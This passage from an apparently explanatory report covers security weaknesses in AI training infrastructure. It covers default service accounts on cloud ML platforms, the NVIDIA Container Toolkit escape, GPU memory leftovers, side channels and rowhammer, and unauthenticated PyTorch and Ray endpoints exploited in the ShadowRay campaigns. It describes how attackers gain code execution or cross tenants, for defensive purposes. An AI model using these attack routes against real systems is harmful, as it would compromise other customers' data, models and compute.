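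Unit 42's *Double Agents* found a similar pattern in Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs AI agents. An agent's default account could read every storage bucket in the customer's project and download some of Google's private container images. Google told the researchers that the account could not alter production images. It also revised its documentation and advised customers to replace the default account with their own, which protects only the customers who make the change.

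### Azure Machine Learning and Amazon SageMaker

Training platforms also store programs alongside data, so permission to edit a file can let someone run code. Orca Security, a cloud-security company, found that Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's training service, kept the scripts for each step of a training pipeline in a storage account and read them again at every scheduled run. Someone who could write to the storage account but had no right to start jobs could run their own code by changing a script and waiting for the next run.

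The script ran with the job's permissions. By default, it could also get a token for the person who created the machine. In Orca's test, that person owned the Azure subscription, and the researcher used the token to make a low-privileged account an owner too.

Microsoft considers this intended behaviour because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the machine. This is consistent, since anyone who can edit a program can decide what it does, but an administrator who lets a colleague upload datasets would not expect to be sharing ownership of the subscription. Microsoft has since clarified its documentation and changed the service so that jobs run from a saved copy of the code. It also plans to turn off the automatic use of the creator's identity by default. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes a related flaw that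 went further, letting people with only a Reader role run code in notebooks. That flaw has also been fixed.

To guard against such tampering, Amazon SageMaker's Python library signs the functions it stores in a bucket with a code, calculated with a secret key, that reveals any change. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026), the library also put the key, unencrypted, in the pipeline's definition. A colleague who could read the definition and write to the bucket could sign a malicious function and run it in another person's pipeline. The flaw did not give anyone access to another customer's account.

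AWS's fix for version 3 of the library keeps the private key, which creates signatures, on the user's computer and puts only the public key, which checks them, in the pipeline. Customers must update their existing pipeline definitions after upgrading, because the old ones still contain the secret. OSV's *CVE-2026-1777* (2026) describes a similar exposure in SageMaker's training jobs seven months earlier. Version 3.2.0 fixed that exposure, but the newer flaw remained until version 3.11.0.

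Default permissions make such flaws more damaging. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker* warns that the roles created during SageMaker's quick setup can include access to other Amazon services, such as Lambda. According to SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI*, SageMaker notebooks have internet access unless the customer configures the network differently, so an attacker can easily send out stolen credentials. SentinelOne adds that Amazon has narrowed one default policy, but only for newly created roles. AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* (2025) cites the security company Tenable's finding that 77% of organisations had an overprivileged default account in Google's Vertex AI notebooks. All three security companies sell products for finding such problems, but customers can check the permissions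 directly.

### GPU clouds

Many AI companies rent GPUs from neoclouds, smaller cloud providers that specialise in them. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports on tests of 32 clusters from 25 neoclouds between April and July 2026. The researchers used publicly known flaws, some more than three years old, and looked for incorrect settings.

The researchers saw information about other tenants through shared storage, monitoring dashboards and the networks that providers use to manage servers. On some shared machines, they broke out of containers and virtual machines and gained root privileges. They could also read other tenants' data, including data from public model-serving systems. At one provider, they combined several flaws to run code in another tenant's environment, which they demonstrated using two accounts they owned.

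The exposed customers included banks, universities, AI laboratories and a national intelligence agency. The providers either confirmed that they had fixed the problems or let the researchers verify the fixes. Nanos and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which rates these providers, and don't say which provider was responsible for each failure. But their results show that commercial services make serious mistakes that attackers can use without new exploits.

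One provider had used vCluster, which gives each tenant a separate Kubernetes control plane (the part that accepts commands and schedules pods), but the tenants' pods still ran on the same machines. A separate control plane stops tenants from managing each other's pods, but it does not stop someone who escapes from a container onto the shared machine. In *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), vCluster says the provider had ignored its recommendations.

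### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw

A container uses the Linux kernel of the machine it runs on, called the host. Many services connect containers to GPUs with NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which makes the host's GPU driver available inside the container. Part of the toolkit runs on the host with high privileges while the container starts.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit that let an attacker use a malicious container image to gain root access to the host. The attacker did not need to corrupt memory or exploit a machine-learning framework. Any customer of a service that accepts container images could supply such an image. If several customers shared the host, the attacker could then read or change all their data and models.

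In July 2025, NVIDIA published a fix for the flaw, which was rated 9.0 (critical), two months after Wiz demonstrated it at a hacking contest. The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw* (2025) cites Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, but this figure doesn't show how many of them ran different customers' containers on one host. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 of NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters, as vulnerable, while The Hacker News lists it as fixed. Administrators can tell whether a cluster has the fix by checking whether the installed toolkit is version 1.17.8 or later.

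Wiz points out that a host can be at risk even if it isn't reachable from the internet, because the attack arrives in the container image. Keeping GPU machines on a private network is therefore not a good reason to postpone the patch. Wiz had found a similar escape in the toolkit in 2024 (CVE-2024-0132). It concludes that providers should not rely on containers alone to separate tenants.

### Containers, gVisor, virtual machines and dedicated hosts

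Providers can strengthen the barrier around a container or use another kind of isolation instead. Google's gVisor places a second kernel between the job and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program written in Go, a memory-safe language, and it handles most of the job's system calls itself. A small virtual machine gives each job its own Linux kernel, and a program called a hypervisor controls the virtual machine's access to the hardware. Providers can also run a customer's jobs on a dedicated host, which has no other tenants.

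| Isolation | What an attacker needs in order to reach another tenant | Cost with GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Container | A flaw in the host's kernel, container software or GPU driver, or one dangerous setting | Almost none |
| gVisor | A flaw in gVisor and usually another in the host, or a flaw in the GPU driver that the job can reach | Slower system calls and file access; supports only certain GPU driver versions and functions |
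| Small virtual machine | A flaw in the hypervisor, or in the GPU or its firmware | Slower start; memory reserved for each machine; usually a whole GPU per tenant |
| Dedicated host | A way in through the network, shared storage or management system, or altered firmware left for the next tenant | Idle GPUs when a job doesn't fill the machine |

gVisor protects GPU jobs less well than ordinary ones. It has to pass many of the job's GPU commands to NVIDIA's driver on the host, so a flaw in the driver can bypass the second kernel. gVisor might not have stopped CVE-2025-23266 either, because the vulnerable part of the toolkit ran outside the container.

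A separate virtual machine for each tenant would have contained that attack. The toolkit would have run inside that machine, so the attacker would have gained root only on a system with no other customers. The provider can still use containers inside each virtual machine for convenience.

Virtual machines run GPU calculations at close to normal speed, so their main drawback is that the provider has less flexibility in allocating memory. A GPU attached directly to a virtual machine can read and write that machine's memory at any time, so the provider normally has to reserve all of it in advance and cannot let anyone else use the spare part. If a server has 2 TB of memory and eight GPUs, each one-GPU virtual machine might reserve 250 GB even for a job that needs 40 GB. Some NVIDIA cards can divide one GPU into several hardware partitions, which reduces the waste for small jobs.

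Security specialists disagree about whether virtual machines are enough. Wiz recommends virtualization as an example of a strong barrier. Nanos and colleagues, who have broken out of some virtual machines themselves, consider it bad design to rely on them alone when tenants share hardware. Linux normally relies on the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can access, when it attaches a GPU to a virtual machine. Hedgehog, a company that sells network isolation, therefore makes too broad a claim when it argues that GPU virtual machines need the IOMMU disabled to perform well. But a provider that does disable it loses an important protection, so customers should ask about it.

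Dedicated hosts are most expensive for small customers. If a job needs one GPU on an eight-GPU server, the other seven sit idle, which wastes $14 an hour at $2 per GPU-hour. A laboratory that fills whole servers avoids this waste, and Nanos and colleagues report that leading laboratories generally rent whole physical machines. Those laboratories also limit the provider's access to their systems, because a dedicated host doesn't protect a tenant from a poorly secured management network.

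### Leftover memory, side channels and bit flips

Tenants who share a GPU can also learn about each other without escaping from a container. A program may leave data in GPU memory when it finishes, and the next program can read that data if neither the driver nor the hardware has cleared it. In 2014, researchers recovered parts of web pages that a browser had left in the memory of NVIDIA and AMD cards.

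In a more recent case, LeftoverLocals, the security company Trail of Bits showed in January 2024 that one program could read data another had left in the small, fast memory that groups of GPU threads share. The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination Technologies, but the researchers did not find it on NVIDIA's cards. On one AMD card, they collected enough data to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user.

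At 2 TB a second, a GPU can overwrite 80 GB of main memory between tenants in 40 milliseconds. The provider must also clear the GPU's smaller memories, which a full reset of the card normally does. To check that memory has been cleared, the provider can fill it with a known pattern from one account, then search for that pattern from another.

A side channel reveals information through effects such as timing or contention for hardware. In 2018, researchers at the University of California, Riverside, used a GPU's performance counters to estimate the number of neurons in another program's neural network on the same card. NVIDIA then gave administrators a way to restrict access to the counters. In 2023, another team ran code on one GPU and inferred similar details about a model on another GPU in the same server by measuring activity in that GPU's cache. Giving each tenant a whole GPU therefore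 may not prevent side-channel attacks if the provider lets tenants' cards access each other's memory. These attacks revealed details of a model's structure, but not its weights or training data.

Rowhammer attacks can change another tenant's data. The attacker reads certain rows of memory so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. *GPUBreach*, a 2026 paper on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, shows how this could break isolation. The GPU's own memory holds its page tables, which determine what memory each program can access. An attacker who flips the right bits there can read and write other programs' memory, and may then gain control of the whole machine by corrupting the GPU driver's data on the CPU.

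NVIDIA's main recommended defence is error-correcting memory (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits and detects double ones. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on an A6000 with ECC off, compared with at most 758 in earlier attacks on that card. With ECC on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. Someone who kept repeating the attack could make the card unavailable about a quarter of the time.

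Lin and colleagues also gained higher privileges with ECC on. Three flipped bits in one protected block can escape detection. Even when the GPU detected a double error, it kept running for about ten milliseconds, long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted data. Lin and colleagues assumed that the IOMMU was enabled, so the IOMMU would not have stopped the attack.

All four cards tested use GDDR6 memory and are common in workstations and smaller cloud offerings. Large training clusters mostly use cards with high-bandwidth memory, which has a different design, so these results don't show that those clusters are vulnerable. A provider that rents out GDDR6 cards should not let tenants take turns on a card while their data is in its memory.

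### Checks for a job's identity, network, storage and metadata

A provider or customer can test most of these protections from inside an ordinary job. Tests that cross tenants need two accounts, both owned by the tester, so that nobody else's data is at risk. Training traffic between a customer's own machines needs separate checks.

| Area | What should be true | Test from inside a job |
|---|---|---|
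| Identity | The job has its own account, with access only to the data and output folder it needs | List all the storage buckets, tables and accounts that the job's credentials can see |
| Identity | The job cannot use the credentials of the person who created the machine | Request the default credentials and check whose name they carry |
| Identity | Credentials expire soon after the job ends | Try to use them the next day |
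| Network | The provider enforces the rules outside the job's pod, and all connections are blocked unless the job needs them | Change every pod setting that customers control, then try to reach an internal address |
| Network | Internal services require a login even from inside the network | Connect to the log, storage and software-installation services without credentials |
| Network | Jobs cannot reach the management controllers of the servers | Try to connect to their network from a job |
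| Storage | Each tenant has separate credentials, as well as a separate folder | Try to list and change a file that belongs to the second account |
| Storage | People who can only upload data cannot change code that a job will run | Edit a stored script and check whether the next run uses it |
| Storage | The software checks who owns a bucket before using it | Point a test upload at a bucket that belongs to the second account |
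| Metadata | The metadata service is blocked, or returns only the job's own limited credentials | Request the machine's identity, credentials and start-up script |

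## Other machines on the training network: PyTorch Distributed and Ray

A training job that runs on several machines also takes input from its peers. PyTorch and TensorFlow do not authenticate these connections, so any machine that can reach the right port can act as a peer. On a shared network, that may include a machine running another customer's job.

### How the machines find each other and what they send

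To start a distributed PyTorch job, a launcher runs the same script on every machine. It gives each process a number and the address of one machine where they all meet. The first process opens TCPStore, a small table of names and values, on that machine. The other processes connect to it, store the details their peers need, and then open direct connections to each other. vLLM, which uses PyTorch's distributed package for some of its traffic, puts its meeting point on port 29500 by default.

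Gradients make up most of the traffic from then on. Suppose eight machines train a model with 7 billion parameters, and each gradient value takes two bytes. Each machine calculates 14 GB of gradients from its own examples, and the job has to add up the gradients from all eight machines before it updates the weights. In the common ring method, each machine sends pieces to its neighbour in two phases, first to add them up and then to share the totals. It sends seven-eighths of 14 GB in each phase, or 24.5 GB per update, which takes about half a second over a 400-gigabit link.

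PyTorch's remote procedure call (RPC) framework lets one machine run a Python function on another. The sender serializes the function and its arguments, and the receiver rebuilds them and calls the function. PyTorch's functions for exchanging ordinary Python objects use pickle, so a peer can put code in those messages too. TensorFlow's equivalent, `tf.train.Server`, executes graphs it receives.

### Why the frameworks leave out authentication

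PyTorch and TensorFlow developers say they left authorization and encryption out of their distributed features for performance reasons. They intend these features for internal communication only, and the warnings in the two security policies are nearly identical. The software accepts connections from anywhere and runs what it receives without checks, so anyone with access to the network can run code with the privileges of the user who started the job.

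Performance explains the missing encryption better than the missing authentication. A job exchanges gradients thousands of times, but a worker only has to prove its identity when it connects, which takes milliseconds. Neither policy includes measurements of how much encryption or authentication would slow a job. The design probably also reflects how researchers used to run large jobs, on machines reserved for one team.

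### Two PyTorch records and two ideas of a peer

In June 2024, SecurityWeek's *Critical PyTorch Vulnerability Can Lead to Sensitive AI Data Theft* reported a flaw in the RPC framework, CVE-2024-5480. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-5480* (2024), a worker could send any Python function to the master, the machine that starts and coordinates the job. The master would call the function without checking which one it was, even if it was the built-in function that runs text as code. The reporters concluded that an attacker could take over master machines and steal data from them.

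PyTorch's maintainers replied that the framework is meant to run functions that other machines send, and that people should use it only in a trusted environment. OSV marks the record as withdrawn on October 1, 2024. Corgea's *Withdrawn Advisory* preserves a similar report with a score of 9.8. The report's publisher withdrew it because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch".

CVE-2024-48063 concerns RemoteModule, a class that places part of a model on another machine and deserializes what its peers send. Tenable lists PyTorch 2.4.1 and earlier as affected, and notes that several parties dispute the record because the behaviour is intended. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* calls it a non-issue and suggests rejecting it too. The rejected record describes much the same behaviour, but this one is only disputed, so a scanner that ignores rejected records may still report it.

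The reporters and the maintainers agree on what the code does but disagree on how much to trust the workers. heise's *Vulnerability in PyTorch allows command injection via RPC on the master node* explains that the attacker must already have access to a worker. The reporters treat that worker as less trusted than the master, while the maintainers assume that one user started every process and trusts them all equally. The maintainers' assumption is reasonable in an ordinary job, because each worker already has the model, the training data and the job's credentials, so someone who controls one worker gains little from the master except more computing power.

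The reporters' assumption fits jobs whose workers do different things. If one worker decodes images from strangers and another holds the storage credentials, a flaw in the image decoder could give an attacker access to both workers. The assumption also fits reinforcement learning jobs that run programs written by the model, and training runs that use machines from several organisations. Such jobs need a boundary between workers, which PyTorch doesn't provide.

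Neither assumption covers a machine outside the job, although PyTorch's own warning does. In *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, the forum thread mentioned earlier, the user passed on the developers' reply about trusted environments, and the team responsible for the scanner removed its warning from the PyTorch package. Nobody in the thread asked which machines could reach the job. Upgrading could not have helped, because the user already had version 2.2.2, OSV's record covers only earlier versions, and newer versions still run the functions they receive.

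### Ray and the ShadowRay campaigns

Ray, developed by Anyscale, is an open-source framework that distributes Python programs, including training jobs, across a cluster. One machine, the head node, accepts jobs and assigns work to the others. Its Jobs API receives a command over the network and runs it. Until November 2025, Ray had no built-in way to check who had sent the command.

Security researchers recorded this as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8. Ray's developers dispute the record because, like PyTorch's, they expect a closed network. Ray's documentation states that "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster", but many operators did not do this. The security company Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had compromised thousands of exposed Ray servers, where they mined cryptocurrency and stole secrets. BeyondMachines dates that campaign,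 known as ShadowRay, from September 2023 to March 2024.

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a second campaign by different attackers that was under way in November 2025 and may have begun in September 2024. The attackers found vulnerable servers by sending out jobs that, if they ran, would contact an address the attackers were watching. They then used Ray's scheduler to run their programs on every machine in a cluster, and corrected those programs using the detailed error messages in Ray's job logs. They used only about 60% of the processors to avoid attention.

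One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. On another server, the attackers had access to a network folder with 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers stole database passwords from jobs' environment variables and configuration files, but say only that the attackers could have copied models.

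The number of exposed servers is uncertain. Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo give "more than 230,000" in one place and "over 200,000" in another, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. The figure doesn't show how many of the servers trained models. Oligo sells software that detects such attacks, but the campaign is good evidence that operators often ignore a warning to run software only on closed networks.

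### The authentication Ray has added

*Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced that Ray would check a shared secret, called a token, on requests to its dashboard, Jobs API and internal services. It described the feature as "opt-out", but the release left it off by default. Miggo's *CVE-2025-34351* describes another vulnerability record, issued for that insecure default. Ray's developers have since been changing the default in stages.

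| Ray version | Release | Token authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | Up to November 2025 | Not available |
| 2.52.0 | November 2025 | Available, off by default |
| 2.59.0 | October 2, 2026 | On by default for local clusters |
| 2.61 | Not yet released on November 29, 2026 | On by default for every cluster |

On November 29, 2026, the newest version on Ray's package page was 2.60.1, so a cluster of several machines could still start without authentication. Even on one machine, if Ray 2.59 finds no token, it logs a warning but still starts an unauthenticated head node from the command line. From 2.61, that command will fail unless the operator creates a token or deliberately turns authentication off. Many users will take time to upgrade. According to pepy.tech's *ray*, the most downloaded version over three months in autumn 2026 was 2.56.1, which accounted for 14% of downloads,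 including those by automated tests.

A token also helps when the network is closed, because an outsider can send requests through a browser inside it. Ray used to reject requests from web pages by checking for the usual browser identification, but Firefox and Safari let a page change that identification. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that researchers combined this with DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat an attacker's website and a program on the user's own computer as the same site. If a developer visited a malicious page, the attacker could then run commands on the developer's local copy of Ray.

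Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on August 17, 2026, and SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* reports that federal agencies had three days to act. The flaw can also expose Ray servers near the developer's machine. An operator who relies on a closed network should therefore treat every laptop with a browser as part of that network.

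All users of a Ray cluster share one token, which never expires. Without separate encryption, Ray sends the token as readable text, so anyone who can observe the traffic can copy it. On Kubernetes, the software that manages Ray clusters can create a different token for each cluster. Ray also supports Kubernetes roles, which let an administrator grant a named person access to one cluster. These roles control who may submit work, but they don't isolate different users' jobs running in the same cluster.

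### Two customers on one Kubernetes cluster

Suppose a clinic trains a PyTorch model on a provider's Kubernetes cluster, using Ray without a token to manage five pods (a head node and four workers). An attacker has used a malicious checkpoint to take over a retailer's job in another namespace, a named division of the same cluster. By default, Kubernetes lets every pod connect to every other pod, even across namespaces. The table shows what the attacker can reach on this flat network, and what remains reachable if the provider gives each job its own network.

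| What the attacker might use | Flat network | One network per job |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's Ray head node | Accepts a job and runs it on any of the five pods | Out of reach |
| Ray's services on the four workers | Accept commands directly | Out of reach |
| PyTorch's table of peer addresses | Lets the attacker read or replace entries | Out of reach |
| PyTorch's connections between workers | Accept false messages, and functions to run if the job uses RPC | Out of reach |
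| Shared file server | Reachable | Still reachable |
| Kubernetes scheduler | Reachable through the cluster's API | Still reachable through the API |
| Container images cached on the machines | Available to pods on the same machine | Still available |

On the flat network, the attacker needs to reach only the Ray head node. A job submitted there runs with the clinic's credentials and can open any storage that the clinic's pods can. Google Cloud makes the same point about Ray on its own Kubernetes service. If a TensorFlow job ran on such a network, the attacker could also reach the bug in TensorFlow's collective operations, which no training example could trigger. The bug would give the attacker little more, because they could already run code by sending an ordinary graph to an open TensorFlow server.

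If the clinic turned on Ray's token but left the network flat, Ray's head node and services would reject the attacker, but the PyTorch processes would not. Although Ray starts those processes, they open their own connections without checking Ray's token. The clinic therefore needs network separation even with the newest version of Ray.

If each job has its own network, the attacker has to go through something that both customers still use. Suppose the provider keeps all checkpoints on one file server and lets the retailer's job write to the clinic's folder. The attacker can leave a malicious pickle file there and wait for the clinic's job to load it, without any direct connection between the two jobs. The open file shares at SAP carried the same risk.

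The scheduler matters because Kubernetes uses pods' namespaces and labels to determine which network they belong to. An attacker who could create a pod in the clinic's namespace with the right label would join the clinic's network as a legitimate peer. An attacker who could read the namespace's secrets would find the Ray token. The provider has to prevent the retailer's account from doing either.

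A machine keeps the container images it has downloaded, and Kubernetes has traditionally let other pods on that machine start from a cached image without checking that they are allowed to download it. An attacker who knows the name of the clinic's image and runs a pod on the same machine can therefore read the training code inside. Administrators can make Kubernetes check with the registry every time, and newer versions can check a pod's credentials themselves before it uses a cached image. A container escape also remains possible when both jobs run on the same machine.

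Red Hat automatically isolates the network of every Ray cluster that customers create in OpenShift AI 3.0. Alibaba Cloud's *Ray on ACK 最佳实践,保障 AI 数据处理/训练/推理等环境的安全部署*, a guide to running Ray on its Kubernetes service, recommends separate namespaces and a separate Ray cluster for each job. Separate clusters also keep jobs from sharing a token.

### What separation, authentication and encryption cost

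Network policies, the rules that set which Kubernetes pods may connect, need very little computing time, but they take work to administer. A job still has to reach storage, the name service and the image registry, and a missing rule can stop it from starting. Policies can also fail without any error. Kubernetes accepts them even if the cluster's networking software does not enforce them, and they often have no effect on pods that use the host machine's network directly.

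Large training jobs usually exchange gradients through remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the network card moves data to and from GPU memory without involving the operating system. Ordinary Kubernetes network policies don't cover that traffic, so the provider has to divide the RDMA network in the switches or network cards, for example with InfiniBand partitions, and update the division whenever machines move between jobs. An operator who has isolated only the ordinary network may still have every tenant on one undivided RDMA network.

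With mutual authentication, both ends of a connection prove their identity, normally with certificates. If each check took two milliseconds of processor time, every process in a job with 1,000 processes that all connect to each other would spend about two seconds on 999 checks, once per job. Real jobs usually open far fewer connections. Issuing and replacing certificates for machines that may exist for only an hour is more work than the checks, although Kubernetes operators can automate it.

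Encryption takes a lot of processor time because it applies to every byte. If one processor core encrypts 5 GB a second, the 24.5 GB that each machine sends per update would take about five seconds instead of half a second. Ten cores could keep up with a 400-gigabit link, but the machine would need about ten more to decrypt what it receives. Software encryption would also force the data through the processor, which RDMA is designed to avoid.

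Few measurements exist of how much encryption slows training overall. In 2025, researchers at the University of Southern California trained models on four NVIDIA GPUs in a confidential mode that encrypts everything leaving a GPU. Each training step took eight times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long in the worst case. That mode protects data even from the machine's owner, so the result probably overstates the slowdown from encrypting only the network. Ray can encrypt its own messages. Its developers report that the overhead is large for small workloads and relatively smaller for large ones, but they give no figures.

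Some newer network cards, such as NVIDIA's ConnectX-7, encrypt traffic in hardware, which should take most of that work off the processor. Without such cards, an operator can encrypt and authenticate the control messages, which are small, and keep the gradients on a separate network. The gradients are then still readable to anyone who controls the switches or cables. An operator may accept this risk inside its own building, but has more reason to encrypt the gradients when a job spans two data centres and they cross another company's lines.
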